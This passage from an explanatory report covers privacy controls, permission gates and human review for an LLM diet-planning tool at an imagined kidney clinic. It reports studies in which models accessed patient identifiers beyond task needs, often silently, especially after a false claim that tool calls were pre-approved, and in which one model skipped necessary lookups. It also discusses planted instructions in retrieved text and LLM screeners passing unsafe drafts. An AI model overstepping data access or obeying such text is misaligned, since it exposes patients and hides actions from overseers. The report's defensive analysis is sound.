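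The tool should always receive the complete medicine list, even if the psychiatric notes stay closed. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a missing laboratory result or allergy can do more harm than a wrong sentence. A privacy filter that hid everything related to mental health would also hide lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. Cutting salt, which is standard advice in kidney disease, can raise lithium to toxic levels.

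The exception covers disclosures and requests but does not mention use within an organisation. For internal use, the clinic's policy must identify which staff need access, to what kinds of information and on what conditions. The policy may allow people involved in treatment to access the entire record if it does so explicitly and includes a justification. HHS does not require anyone to review each use.

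The clinic should not assume that the treatment exception covers prompts sent to a hosted model, because the host is a contractor and not a health care provider. According to the text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the standard binds business associates as well as covered entities. A dietitian can therefore open the whole record, while the prompt includes only what a diet plan needs, such as laboratory results, medicines, allergies and usual diet. The software can replace the patient's name with a temporary code and restore it when the draft comes back. The prompt is still PHI, but a leak would do less damage.

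### Emergency access

The Security Rule requires a procedure for obtaining PHI in an emergency. Suppose a patient of the hypothetical clinic arrives at its weekend service with dangerously high potassium, and the physician on duty has never treated her. He needs to know what she has been eating, so he selects emergency access, types a reason and gets access to her record for 24 hours. The privacy officer reviews the entry on Monday.

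Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, recommend a logged override of this kind because an absolute block may encourage people to work around it. Only a logged-in person should be able to use the override. Typing "this is an emergency" into a prompt should not unlock records, because anyone could do that. Frequent overrides usually mean that the list of care relationships is out of date, so the privacy officer should count the overrides as well as read their log entries.

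### Checking permissions before retrieval

Giving the model access to everything and telling it what to keep from whom is a poor safeguard. Once a record is in the prompt, the model generates its answer from both the record and the instruction. The instruction makes disclosure less likely, but the model may still paraphrase the record or use it to choose the menu. The record has also already reached the model's host and perhaps its logs.

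Thornton and colleagues put the decision in ordinary software, which they call a gate, between the model and the documents. At the invented clinic, their sequence would work like this:

1. The dietitian opens a patient's chart and asks for a plan. The software, not the model, attaches her identity and the patient's record number to the request.
2. The search index returns the identifiers of documents that might be relevant, but none of their text.
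3. The gate compares each document's label with the dietitian's role and care relationships. It refuses anything that the policy does not expressly permit.
4. The document store releases the permitted documents.
5. The tool places them in the prompt.

The gate does not use the wording of a request, so rephrasing the request cannot make it release more. The check runs before any text leaves the store because even a ranked list of results can reveal something about documents the user is not allowed to see. Thornton and colleagues tested the gate's decisions and found that all of them matched their policy, but they did not test the retrieval sequence around the gate.

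As well as checking the dietitian's permissions, the gate has to reject any document whose record number differs from that of the open chart. She may treat two patients with the same surname, and a permissions check alone would allow documents from either.

Lee and colleagues tested how well instructions work without a gate. They gave five models 100 synthetic patient records and clinical tasks such as staging kidney disease and checking drug interactions. One tool returned names, addresses and other identifiers that the tasks did not need, while two others returned clinical data without identifiers. Each identifier was a "canary", a planted value that the researchers could search for in the models' answers.

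Under the strictest written policy, three of the models still opened the identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In roughly half to nine-tenths of those trials, no identifier appeared in the answer, so a dietitian reading the draft could not have told that the model had opened them. Opening the identifiers did not clearly make the answers more complete.

These rates come from a deliberately hostile test in which six of the seven request wordings pressured the model. Across the three prompts that did not invite the models to gather everything, the models opened identifiers in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain, but in 43% to 76% when it falsely claimed that someone had already approved all tool calls. A hurried staff member could easily make a similar claim without meaning harm.

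The other two models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifiers unnecessarily, and GPT-5.5 stopped doing so once the prompt contained a restriction. Newer models may be at least as careful. However, under one of the written restrictions, Claude also skipped 15.4% of the lookups in tasks that did require an identifier, such as confirming a date of birth.

Lee and colleagues then placed a check in front of the tool and ran it on 5,188 calls that one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had proposed. When DeepSeek checked its own calls, it let through 12 of the 1,356 unnecessary ones and blocked 48 of the 3,832 necessary ones. Claude let through no unnecessary calls and blocked 22 necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but this was almost guaranteed because it used the researchers' labels. The model-based checks also had the researchers' criterion in their instructions,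 so they would probably do worse without it. A diet-planning tool has only a few types of task, and the type is known when it makes a call, so the fixed rule should be enough.

### Who writes the permissions

Having an LLM label thousands of documents would save a lot of work, but a gate enforces whatever labels it receives, including wrong ones. Thornton and colleagues tested seven configurations of six models on this task. The models' labels for the kind of information in a document matched the human labels on 78% to 86% of documents, but their lists of roles allowed to read it matched on only 23% to 80%. Depending on the configuration, the models' labels led the gate to permit between 9 and 64 requests that the human policy refused.

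One person wrote the human labels, so some of this disagreement may be a matter of opinion. The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed when the researchers repeated the same labelling request five times. A document's text often doesn't show who should read it, because that depends on how a clinic divides its work. An LLM can reasonably suggest that a note concerns mental health, but the clinic's privacy officer should decide which roles may open it.

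### Hostile text and other readers

Retrieved text can contain instructions that someone planted to mislead the model. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that checking the user's identity does not help if the user is entitled to read the document, and it describes checking permissions again before retrieved text enters the model. The clinic can also accept documents only from known sources and tell the model to treat retrieved text only as information. The model may not obey, so the limits on tool calls matter more. If the model can read only one patient's record and save only a draft, a planted instruction can do little more than spoil that draft, which a dietitian still has to review.

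Filtering documents also cannot control what the model does with the ones it receives, as *Permit* (2026) points out. This matters because people other than the requester will read the plan. The dietitian may see that a patient takes medicine for HIV, but the patient's daughter, who cooks for her and has proxy access, may not know. The daughter would find out if the plan said that a food was left out because of the HIV medicine. The tool can avoid this by putting the reasons in a separate note for the dietitian and only foods and amounts in the family's copy.

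### Encryption and keys

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. Encryption in transit protects data while it moves between the clinic, the supplier and the model's host. Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as the files on a stolen laptop. Neither protects against someone who logs in with a valid password, because the software decrypts the data for them.

Encryption can also spare the clinic from having to report a breach. HHS explains in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) that its notification duties apply only to "unsecured" PHI. Stored data that meets the encryption standard in HHS's guidance counts as secured, so a clinic that lost a properly encrypted laptop would not have to notify patients. The key should never be on the same device, because a thief who took both could read everything.

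If the supplier holds the encryption keys, its staff or an intruder in its systems may be able to decrypt the clinic's records. If the clinic controls them, it can cut off the supplier's access by withdrawing a key, but the records would be lost if the clinic lost the key. A clinic with four dietitians will probably want a specialised key-management service, with two named people able to recover access.

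The model's host normally has to decrypt a prompt to process it, so encryption in transit does not hide the data from the host. Researchers have developed ways to search encrypted or deliberately blurred data, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that such protections commonly reduce speed, usefulness or retrieval quality. A kidney clinic should be wary of losing retrieval quality, since a search could miss a document that mentions warfarin.

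### Separation, retention and deletion

A supplier that serves many clinics may keep all their records in one database and use a filter to show each clinic only its own. A faulty query could then show one clinic another clinic's patient records. A separate search index and encryption key for each clinic would limit the damage, and clinics should ask for both.

The clinic should limit data retention through both a software setting and a contract clause. A host may keep prompts for a time to investigate misuse or diagnose faults, even if it has promised not to train on them. The clinic should find out whether its no-retention setting also covers uploaded files, saved conversations and error reports. It can check this with the canary method, in which staff send a prompt about an imaginary patient with a distinctive name, wait until the retention period ends, and ask the supplier to search all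 its systems for that name.

Search indexes and caches need to be updated whenever the record changes. If a physician adds warfarin to the medicine list but the index updates only overnight, a recommendation drafted that afternoon will not account for it. The tool should also repeat the permission check before it reuses a cached answer, because the person asking may have lost access since the tool stored the answer.

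Deleted data can survive in backups. HHS's *Security and Privacy* requires retrievable exact copies of electronic PHI, as well as procedures for disposing of PHI and for wiping storage devices before reuse. Suppose the invented clinic deletes a rejected draft on 1 March. The draft leaves the index that night and the host's copy expires after 30 days, but the supplier keeps backups for 90 days, so the last copy survives until 30 May. If the supplier restores a pre-deletion backup in April, the draft returns, so the supplier needs a list of deletions to reapply after every restoration. Approved plans are part of the medical record, and the clinic must keep them for as long as state law requires.

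### A hosted model or one on site

Running the model on the clinic's own computers keeps prompts in the building and involves one fewer contractor. The clinic also decides when the model changes, so its test results stay valid for longer. But it has to install security updates, guard the hardware and keep the service running, which a small clinic may do less well than a large host. If the supplier's engineers maintain the system remotely, the clinic still has to limit what they can see.

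The choice also affects which models are available. A clinic with enough hardware can run DeepSeek V4 Pro or GPT-OSS-120b because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Under the strictest policy in Lee and colleagues' test, both models still opened identifiers unnecessarily, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were accessed through their developers' services, did not. But Qwen3.6-Plus, whose weights are also unpublished, did no better than the open models, so a hosted model won't necessarily avoid opening identifiers it doesn't need.

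For the hypothetical clinic, a hosted model is probably better if the host signs the required contract and agrees to delete prompts promptly. The clinic can still control the gate, the permission lists and the search index. A hospital with its own security staff has a stronger case for running the model on site.

### What 45 CFR 164.312 requires now

The technical part of the Security Rule requires the clinic to limit access to authorised people and programs, give each user a unique name or number, have an emergency procedure, and verify that anyone seeking access is who they claim to be. The clinic must also protect PHI from improper changes and during transmission. A separate requirement covers recording activity.

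Encryption and automatic logoff are "addressable", which means the clinic must assess whether each measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. It may consider its size, its technical abilities, the cost and the risk. If the measure is reasonable and appropriate, the clinic must adopt it. If not, the clinic must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. The invented clinic would struggle to justify leaving its drafts unencrypted, since most software now includes encryption.

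On 6 January 2025, HHS proposed the first major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule since 2013. The table compares the parts that matter most for a recommendation tool. It draws on the proposal and the summary in HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*.

| Subject | Current rule | January 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Addressable | Required in storage and transmission, with limited exceptions |
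| Login | Verify identity by a method the clinic chooses | Multi-factor login, such as a password plus a code, with limited exceptions |
| Identities | A unique identifier for each user | Identifiers for devices and software too, and separate accounts for administrative work |
| Network | No specific duty to divide it | Divide it so that an intruder in one system cannot easily reach others |
| Suppliers | A contract with satisfactory assurances | An expert's written analysis and a certification every 12 months as well |
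| Recovery | Backup and recovery plans | Written procedures to restore certain systems and data within 72 hours |
| Testing | Periodic evaluation | Vulnerability scans every six months and a simulated attack every year |

The exceptions to encryption are narrow. They cover some medical devices, some emergencies, and older technology that cannot support encryption and that the organisation has a plan to replace. A patient could also ask for an unencrypted copy of her records after the clinic had explained the risk, but the clinic's patient portal would still need encryption.

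None of this is in force. Higgins and Hafkey (2026) report in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* that HHS had projected final action for May 2026 but has moved the proposal to its long-term agenda and now projects July 2027. Organisations would have 240 days from publication to comply, so a rule published in July 2027 would bind the invented clinic from about March 2028. Some existing supplier contracts could run unchanged until about September 2028.

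The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to finalise only the less controversial parts. It also cautions that HHS's dates are projections and could change again.

### The case for and against the proposal

Supporters of the proposal can point out that breaches affecting 500 or more people rose by 102% between 2018 and 2023, and that those in 2023 affected 167 million people, according to Healthcare Law Insights. HHS argues that encryption is now cheap and widely available, and that most organisations should already be using it. On this view, the proposal mainly replaces a debate about what is "reasonable" with a clear instruction, which could help a small clinic without a security lawyer.

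HHS also describes a breach at a Rhode Island health system caused by a stolen laptop. Investigators found signs that the organisation had decided to encrypt its data but had not done so. The case supports HHS's proposal to require working controls as well as written policies. It is weaker evidence against the current rule, which already required the organisation to carry out a measure it had judged appropriate.

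Opponents worry mostly about cost. HHS received more than 4,000 comments, and Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) reports concerns about expense, feasibility and the burden on small and rural providers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) argued that the proposal may go too far by requiring encryption in nearly all cases. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations* recounts that HHS had earlier proposed mandatory encryption for health data sent over open networks, but made it addressable in the final rule.

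For a recommendation tool, the objection to encryption seems weak because modern hosting services usually include it. The objection to the recurring paperwork is stronger because an annual compliance audit, a simulated attack, and a regularly updated network map would take a larger share of the budget at a clinic with four dietitians than at a hospital. HHS could keep the encryption and login requirements and give small providers more time to meet the others, or simpler versions of them. The invented clinic has little reason to wait for the final rule before turning on encryption and multi-factor login and separating its administrative accounts.

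HHS states that it is not prescribing any particular method of access control, so the proposal would leave a gap that matters for LLM tools. A supplier could encrypt every file, require a code at each login and still give its retrieval service one account that reads every patient's record. The clinic would have to rule this out in the contract, then test it by asking the tool for a record that the logged-in user has no right to see.

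## Setting up human review of recommendations

Access rules can stop the tool from sending a draft to a patient, but they can't determine whether the draft is safe, so a dietitian at the invented clinic makes that judgement. The clinic has to decide which drafts she reads, how long she has, what her screen shows, and what she can do when she disagrees with the tool.

### Four arrangements and the errors each lets through

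A clinic can have dietitians approve every draft, approve only the riskier ones, check a sample after patients have received their plans, or review only the drafts that an automatic check flags. The table compares these arrangements for the invented clinic, which produces 500 drafts a week, 30 of them with a clinically important error. The figures assume that each review takes four minutes and that sorting by risk sends 300 drafts to a dietitian, including 27 of the 30 faulty ones. They also assume that the sample covers 10% of drafts and that the automatic check flags 60% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones.

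| Arrangement | Dietitians' time per week | Faulty drafts that reach patients unread | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every draft | 33 hours | 0 | Those the dietitian overlooks |
| Approve by risk level | 20 hours | 3 | Those she overlooks, and errors for patients whose records wrongly suggest low risk |
| Sample after release | 3 hours | 30 | All of them at first, and rare faults for weeks |
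| Review only on a warning | 4 hours | 12 | Those she overlooks, and errors for which nobody wrote a check |

Sampling takes little work and shows roughly how often the tool goes wrong, but it protects few of the patients affected by its errors. Suppose an update to the food database introduces a fault that affects five drafts a week. If each draft has a 10% chance of being sampled, the chance that at least one faulty draft is sampled in a given week is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Even if the dietitians recognised the fault every time they saw it, the clinic would take two or three weeks on average to find it. By then about a dozen patients would have a faulty plan.

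Warnings only work for errors that someone foresaw. A clinic that read only the plans flagged by NutriOrion's label search would have sent plans with leafy greens to patients on warfarin without anyone reading them first. A check that crashed would also produce no warning, so the software should hold any draft with an unfinished check.

In the US, releasing drafts without review would also take the tool outside FDA's exemption for decision support and trigger California's AI notice requirement. The hypothetical clinic should therefore have a dietitian approve every draft, using the risk level to decide how closely to read it. Sampling is still useful as a second check on approved plans.

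### A rule for sorting nutrition drafts

A kidney clinic can't use kidney disease alone to decide which drafts get a full review, because nearly every draft would qualify. The rule below gives a draft a full review if any one entry applies, and a short review otherwise. If data such as a potassium result is missing, the software holds the draft until someone obtains it, because a dietitian can't check the plan without it. The limits are examples, and the clinic's physicians and dietitians would have to set their own.

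| Fact | What triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | A potassium or fluid limit, dialysis, a transplant, type 1 diabetes or heart failure | Full review |
| Medicines | Warfarin, lithium, insulin or another drug that can cause low blood sugar, or a recent change to a drug that raises potassium | Full review |
| Age | Under 18, or over 75 with recent weight loss | Full review |
| Pregnancy | Pregnant or breastfeeding | Full review |
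| Eating disorder | Any history, however old | Full review, with calorie figures left out of the patient's copy unless the dietitian adds them |
| Missing data | No potassium result or confirmed medicine list from the past three months, or no answer about allergies, pregnancy or eating disorders | Hold |

The medicines entry covers only recent changes to potassium-raising drugs because many kidney patients take one for blood pressure. Age and pregnancy are included partly because Bilen and colleagues found low-calorie plans for teenagers, and Liu and colleagues found them for pregnant women.

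A single match is enough because a points system would let a healthy weight and good blood pressure offset the risk from taking warfarin. The software should also check the draft itself, and move a low-risk patient's plan up to full review if it contains a salt substitute or starfruit, or provides fewer than 1,200 kcal a day. Any staff member could move a draft to a higher level of review, but only a dietitian could move one to a lower level.

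The invented patient has chronic kidney disease with a potassium limit, type 2 diabetes and a prescription for warfarin. The potassium limit and the warfarin would each trigger a full review, but the diabetes would do so only if the patient also took insulin or a similar drug. If the latest potassium result were four months old, the software would hold the draft until the patient had a new blood test.

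The rule can only use facts that someone has recorded. If another hospital prescribed the warfarin and the clinic's list omits it, this patient would still get a full review because of the potassium limit, but the dietitian would have no reason to check vitamin K. A patient with mild kidney disease and the same medicine missing from the list would get only a short review. Requiring a recently confirmed medicine list reduces this risk. The clinic could reduce it further by asking each patient, before the tool drafts anything, whether anyone has started, stopped or changed a medicine.

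### Who reviews, and what the screen shows

The reviewer needs to be able to write the plan herself. *The Effectiveness of Medical Nutrition Therapy* (2025), a position paper of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, supports giving everyone with a nutrition-related condition access to dietary treatment from a registered dietitian nutritionist. The Academy represents dietitians, so it has an interest in promoting this view, but planning a kidney diet does require their training. The invented clinic should also require anyone doing full reviews to have experience with kidney patients.

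The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a licensed physician, "rather than any user", to review all AI outputs before they affect care. It allows for other professionals to contribute in a team, but leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician. Applied literally, this would require a physician to reread 500 meal plans a week that a dietitian, who probably knows more about food, had just approved. It would be more sensible to send the physician only the drafts that raise a question about a drug dose or a potassium limit.

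Even a qualified reviewer needs to see the facts next to the draft. The table shows what the screen might display for the invented patient, using invented values.

| On screen | For the invented patient | What the dietitian can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Potassium 5.6 mmol/L, nine days old; INR 2.4; warfarin on a medicine list confirmed last week | Whether the draft used current facts |
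| Calculated nutrients | Wednesday has 2.9 g of potassium against a limit of 2 g | Which food causes the excess |
| Cited guideline | The passage itself, its date and the patients it covers | Whether advice for high blood pressure also suits kidney disease |
| Missing information | No record of how often the patient eats leafy greens | Whether to telephone before approving |

Ordinary software, not the model, should calculate the nutrients. In this example, the dietitian traces Wednesday's excess to a salt substitute in the soup and removes it. She then phones the patient about leafy greens, because she needs to know the patient's usual diet to tell whether the plan would change their vitamin K intake. The call alone could take more than four minutes, so the clinic should treat four minutes as an average, not a limit.

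### Thirty-three hours a week

Reviewing 500 drafts a week at four minutes each takes 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. That is 8 hours 20 minutes a week for each of the four dietitians, or 1 hour 40 minutes a day. If one is on leave, the other three each need about 2 hours 15 minutes a day.

Risk sorting saves less time than it might seem to if a dietitian still reads every draft. With five minutes for each of the 300 full reviews and two for each of the 200 short ones, the total is

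$\frac{300 \times 5 + 200 \times 2}{60} \approx 31.7 \text{ hours}$

The clinic saves less than two hours a week but spends a quarter more time on each of the drafts most likely to harm someone. If full reviews take six minutes, total review time rises to almost 37 hours a week, more than without sorting. With five-minute full reviews, releasing the 200 low-risk drafts to patients unread would cut the total to 25 hours, but under the earlier assumptions, three of those drafts a week, or 156 a year, would be faulty.

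Suppose dietitians have 500 drafts to review each week, but managers schedule only 15 hours for the work. If the dietitians spend four minutes on each draft, they finish 225 and the other 275 join the queue every week. After four weeks, 1,100 drafts are waiting, and some of the laboratory results they rely on are out of date. If the dietitians review all 500 each week instead, each draft gets 1 minute 48 seconds. The records would still show 500 approvals a week, so managers might not notice that the reviews had become superficial.

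The clinic can avoid this by limiting the number of drafts to what its dietitians have time to review, which would be 225 a week in this case. No draft should go out unreviewed, however long it has waited. The clinic can use some of the time the tool saves for review. If a dietitian needs 20 minutes to write a plan by hand, 500 plans would take 167 hours, so the tool would still save about 134 hours a week after a proper review.

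### Using an LLM to screen drafts first

A clinic short of time may want a second LLM to read the drafts and pass on only the doubtful ones. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge", meaning that one model assesses another's output against written criteria. Two scoping reviews, which map the research on a subject, examined its use in healthcare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 studies, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49.

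In 13 studies that Li, Li and colleagues compared, the models agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of judgements, with a median of 83%. But agreement is a poor measure when faults are rare. At the invented clinic, a screener that passed every draft would agree with a perfect expert 94% of the time and catch no faults. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero for that screener. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies that reported it. This is better evidence, but a clinic would still need to know what share of dangerous drafts the screener passed.

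The studies also used few experts. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts to validate the model's judgements, and the other 36 used a median of three. With so few experts, the result can depend heavily on who they are. One study in the other review found 83% agreement between a model and at least one expert, but only 51% between the model and the majority of experts.

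None of the 49 studies tested whether the judging model had, or properly used, information about the patient's other diseases and medicines. This is a serious gap for diet advice, because a model given only the menu cannot account for the patient's use of warfarin.

Two models may also share a blind spot. If both learned from similar text, the second may pass an error because it doesn't recognise it either, and their agreement would then look reassuring. Li, Akhtar and colleagues illustrate the effect with three models that vote on each output. If each is wrong with probability $p = 0.15$ and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

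$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.061$

If the errors have a correlation of $r = 0.6$, the probability becomes

$P + r(p - P) \approx 0.114$

If the models' errors are correlated, using three models costs three times as much as using one and reduces the error rate only from 15% to about 11%. The correlation is an assumption based on a finding that two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both erred, but that possibility is a good reason to use a screener from a different developer.

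Giving each model a separate job creates another problem, because each added check can be wrong. If one model checks nutrients, another medicines and a third clarity, and each is wrong 15% of the time, $1 - 0.85^3$ or about 39% of drafts receive at least one wrong verdict. At the clinic, that would be 193 drafts a week. Many of the wrong verdicts would be false alarms, which don't injure patients but take up the dietitians' time.

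In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested which errors LLM screeners miss. They wrote 500 fictional lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment, and had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini label the proposals under four sets of instructions. When the proposed drug was wrong, the models recognised this in 90% to 100% of cases. When a vital fact such as the stage of the cancer was missing, they chose the label for insufficient information in at most 58% of cases. They did worst with treatments that suited the tumour but needed a specialist's review because the patient was frail or had already had extensive treatment. They labelled at most 17% of these correctly, and under one set of instructions GPT-4o approved 31 of the 60 outright.

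A program with fixed rules and no LLM labelled 87% of the missing-information cases and 93% of the needs-review cases correctly. The comparison favours the program because the same researchers wrote the rules and the cases. It also used GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one would probably detect more of the gaps. Even so, fixed rules are a sensible way to check whether a record contains a potassium result. Someone must first decide which facts are essential, and this can be difficult. Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases, and one of them chose "insufficient information" for only one of the ten cases that the researchers had put in that category.

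The invented clinic could let an LLM add warnings and move drafts up to full review, but not approve drafts or shorten a dietitian's review. The LLM should be given the same record as the dietitian. Li, Li and colleagues also favour using these models to flag problem cases for clinicians, and suggest human review when models disagree. A strong current model might well catch errors that a tired dietitian overlooks. If silent running on the clinic's own drafts showed this, the clinic could reasonably reconsider how long short reviews need to be.

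### Authority to reject a draft or stop the tool

A dietitian should be able to reject a draft as quickly as she can approve one. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form and a conversation with a manager, the clinic is encouraging approval. The clinic also shouldn't set targets for drafts approved per hour. The World Medical Association opposes using data about clinicians' work to penalise them or to set unrealistic quotas.

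Reviewers should be able to stop the tool as well as reject single drafts, because a fault may affect other drafts. If a dietitian finds another patient's laboratory results in two drafts on the same morning, she should be able to stop the tool for the whole clinic without asking anyone. A named person should have to confirm the repair before the tool restarts. While it is off, the dietitians would write the urgent plans by hand, starting with patients whose drafts would need a full review, so they need to stay practiced at writing plans without the tool.

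EU law will require some of this for high-risk systems. A kidney-diet tool in Lyon will probably be covered once the duties for medical devices begin in August 2028. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used, and sorting drafts by risk fits this requirement well. The provider can build the safeguards into the product or specify measures for the clinic to carry out.

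As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

In a safe state, a diet tool would send no more drafts, and staff could still open approved plans. If the fault has already affected approved plans, the clinic also has to contact the patients on those plans.

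Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output, nor does it set a minimum review time or detection rate. Its rule that two people must confirm a result covers only certain biometric identification systems. Providers must make it possible for the people overseeing a system to be aware of automation bias, a requirement a supplier might try to meet with a training slide. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes an asymmetric division of responsibility for reducing this bias between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A separate article, summarised in Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, requires those organisations to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinic that reprimanded its dietitians for using a system's stop button would be hard to defend under that article.

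### Who answers for an approved error

Professional bodies mostly hold the person who approves the advice responsible. In 2024, the federation of US medical licensing boards (FSMB) published the guidance *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. According to Law360, it holds doctors responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions, and their duties continue if they reject an AI tool's recommendation. The UK's pharmacy regulator also holds pharmacists personally accountable for decisions they make with AI, Pharmacy.biz reported.

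Dietitians have less specific guidance. The British Dietetic Association gives the registered dietitian overall responsibility for a patient's dietetic care even when she delegates parts of it, but its guidance concerns delegation to colleagues. In the US, the Commission on Dietetic Registration's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Continuing Professional Education* (2025) call for human review of all AI output, but only in course materials. The HCPC, which regulates UK dietitians, was still gathering evidence in July 2026, when its *New research into the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a study of how registrants use AI.

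The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and American Society for Nutrition (2026) told HHS in February that the US has no harmonised federal framework for decision-support tools that are not medical devices. They listed the gaps as liability, documentation, audits and how far clinicians may rely on a tool.

Making the reviewer responsible gives her a reason to read carefully and lets patients know whom to ask, but it can also be unfair. Smith, Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop for the body that oversees the UK's health regulators. Some participants saw nothing new in the problem, since clinicians who dictate notes for someone else to type have always had to check them before signing. Smith, Ives and colleagues also warn against creating "moral crumple zones", in which frontline staff take the blame for failures of a system they barely control. The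 participants were mainly regulators and health service users. Professionals who use AI did not take part because a commission set up by the UK's medicines regulator was consulting them separately.

The World Medical Association places final responsibility for treatment on the physician, but wants legal liability shared in proportion to each party's part in designing, deploying and using the system. At the invented clinic, a dietitian who overlooked a clearly displayed potassium excess would bear much of the responsibility. If the screen had omitted the warfarin, or her manager had given her less than two minutes to review each draft, more of the responsibility should fall on the supplier or the clinic.

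Courts have said little about such tools, and two US cases offer differing guidance. Weiss (2018) describes a New Jersey case in which a woman died after her doctor prescribed an unusual combination of two drugs for weight loss. Her husband sued the doctor and the company whose software had allegedly endorsed the combination. The trial court rejected his expert witness and ruled for both defendants. In March 2018, an appeal court reversed that decision, allowing the claims against both to proceed without deciding who was at fault.

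In the other case, Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, the developer licensed its heart disease prevention software on terms that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. The court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care on those matters, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. A similar clause in the invented clinic's contract could leave the clinic and its dietitians responsible for a fault in the supplier's software. Stanford HAI advises hospitals to negotiate over such disclaimers and use the contract to make developers bear a fair share of the liability. The clinic should do so before it signs, and should refuse a clause that makes its dietitians responsible for errors they could not find from the screen.

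## How often reviewers catch errors, and what helps

A dietitian with the right training, a good screen and enough time may still approve a dangerous plan. How well review protects the invented clinic's patients depends on the share of errors reviewers catch. Researchers have measured something similar with physicians, most of whom missed most of the errors.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

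Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. In a simulation, each physician read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies as needed before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

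PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of the four errors in AI-generated drafts, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it without edits. At least 65% missed the error, so at least one physician in five must have edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic therefore can't assume that a physician who edited a draft caught its error.

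Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, the problem could be worse at the invented clinic, where 6% of drafts contain a clinically important error, compared with 22% in the simulation. But the physicians also knew that no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them less careful than usual. Clinicians do seem choosier in practice. In one live pilot covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, though such figures don't show how many errors they caught.

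### Calculating how many errors reach patients

The number of faulty drafts that reach patients is

$R = N \times e \times (1 - d)$

where $N$ is the number of drafts, $e$ is the share with a clinically important error, and $d$ is the detection rate. The invented clinic has 500 drafts a week and an error rate of 0.06, so $N \times e$ is 30. The 6% is an assumption, but it is not far-fetched. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death.

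If the clinic's dietitians missed errors as often as the physicians in Biro's study did, 13 to 15 of every 20 errors would get through, or about 20 to 22 of the 30 faulty drafts each week. The table shows results for other detection rates.

| Detection rate | Faulty drafts reaching patients each week | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5 | 1,170 |
| 35% | 19.5 | 1,014 |
| 50% | 15 | 780 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 390 |
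| 90% | 3 | 156 |

It is uncertain how well the physicians' results apply to dietitians. The study had only 20 physicians. If 13 of them miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 44% to 86%, which would mean 13 to 26 missed faulty drafts a week at the clinic. The study also tested only four errors, none of which concerned food. Primary care physicians answer messages on every subject, whereas a kidney dietitian spends most of the day on the questions the drafts address and may have the patient's potassium result and the calculated nutrients beside the draft. These differences should help her catch errors, but the rarer faults and the daily repetition probably won't. The estimate of 20 to 22 missed drafts a week is best used as a warning until the clinic has measured its own rate.

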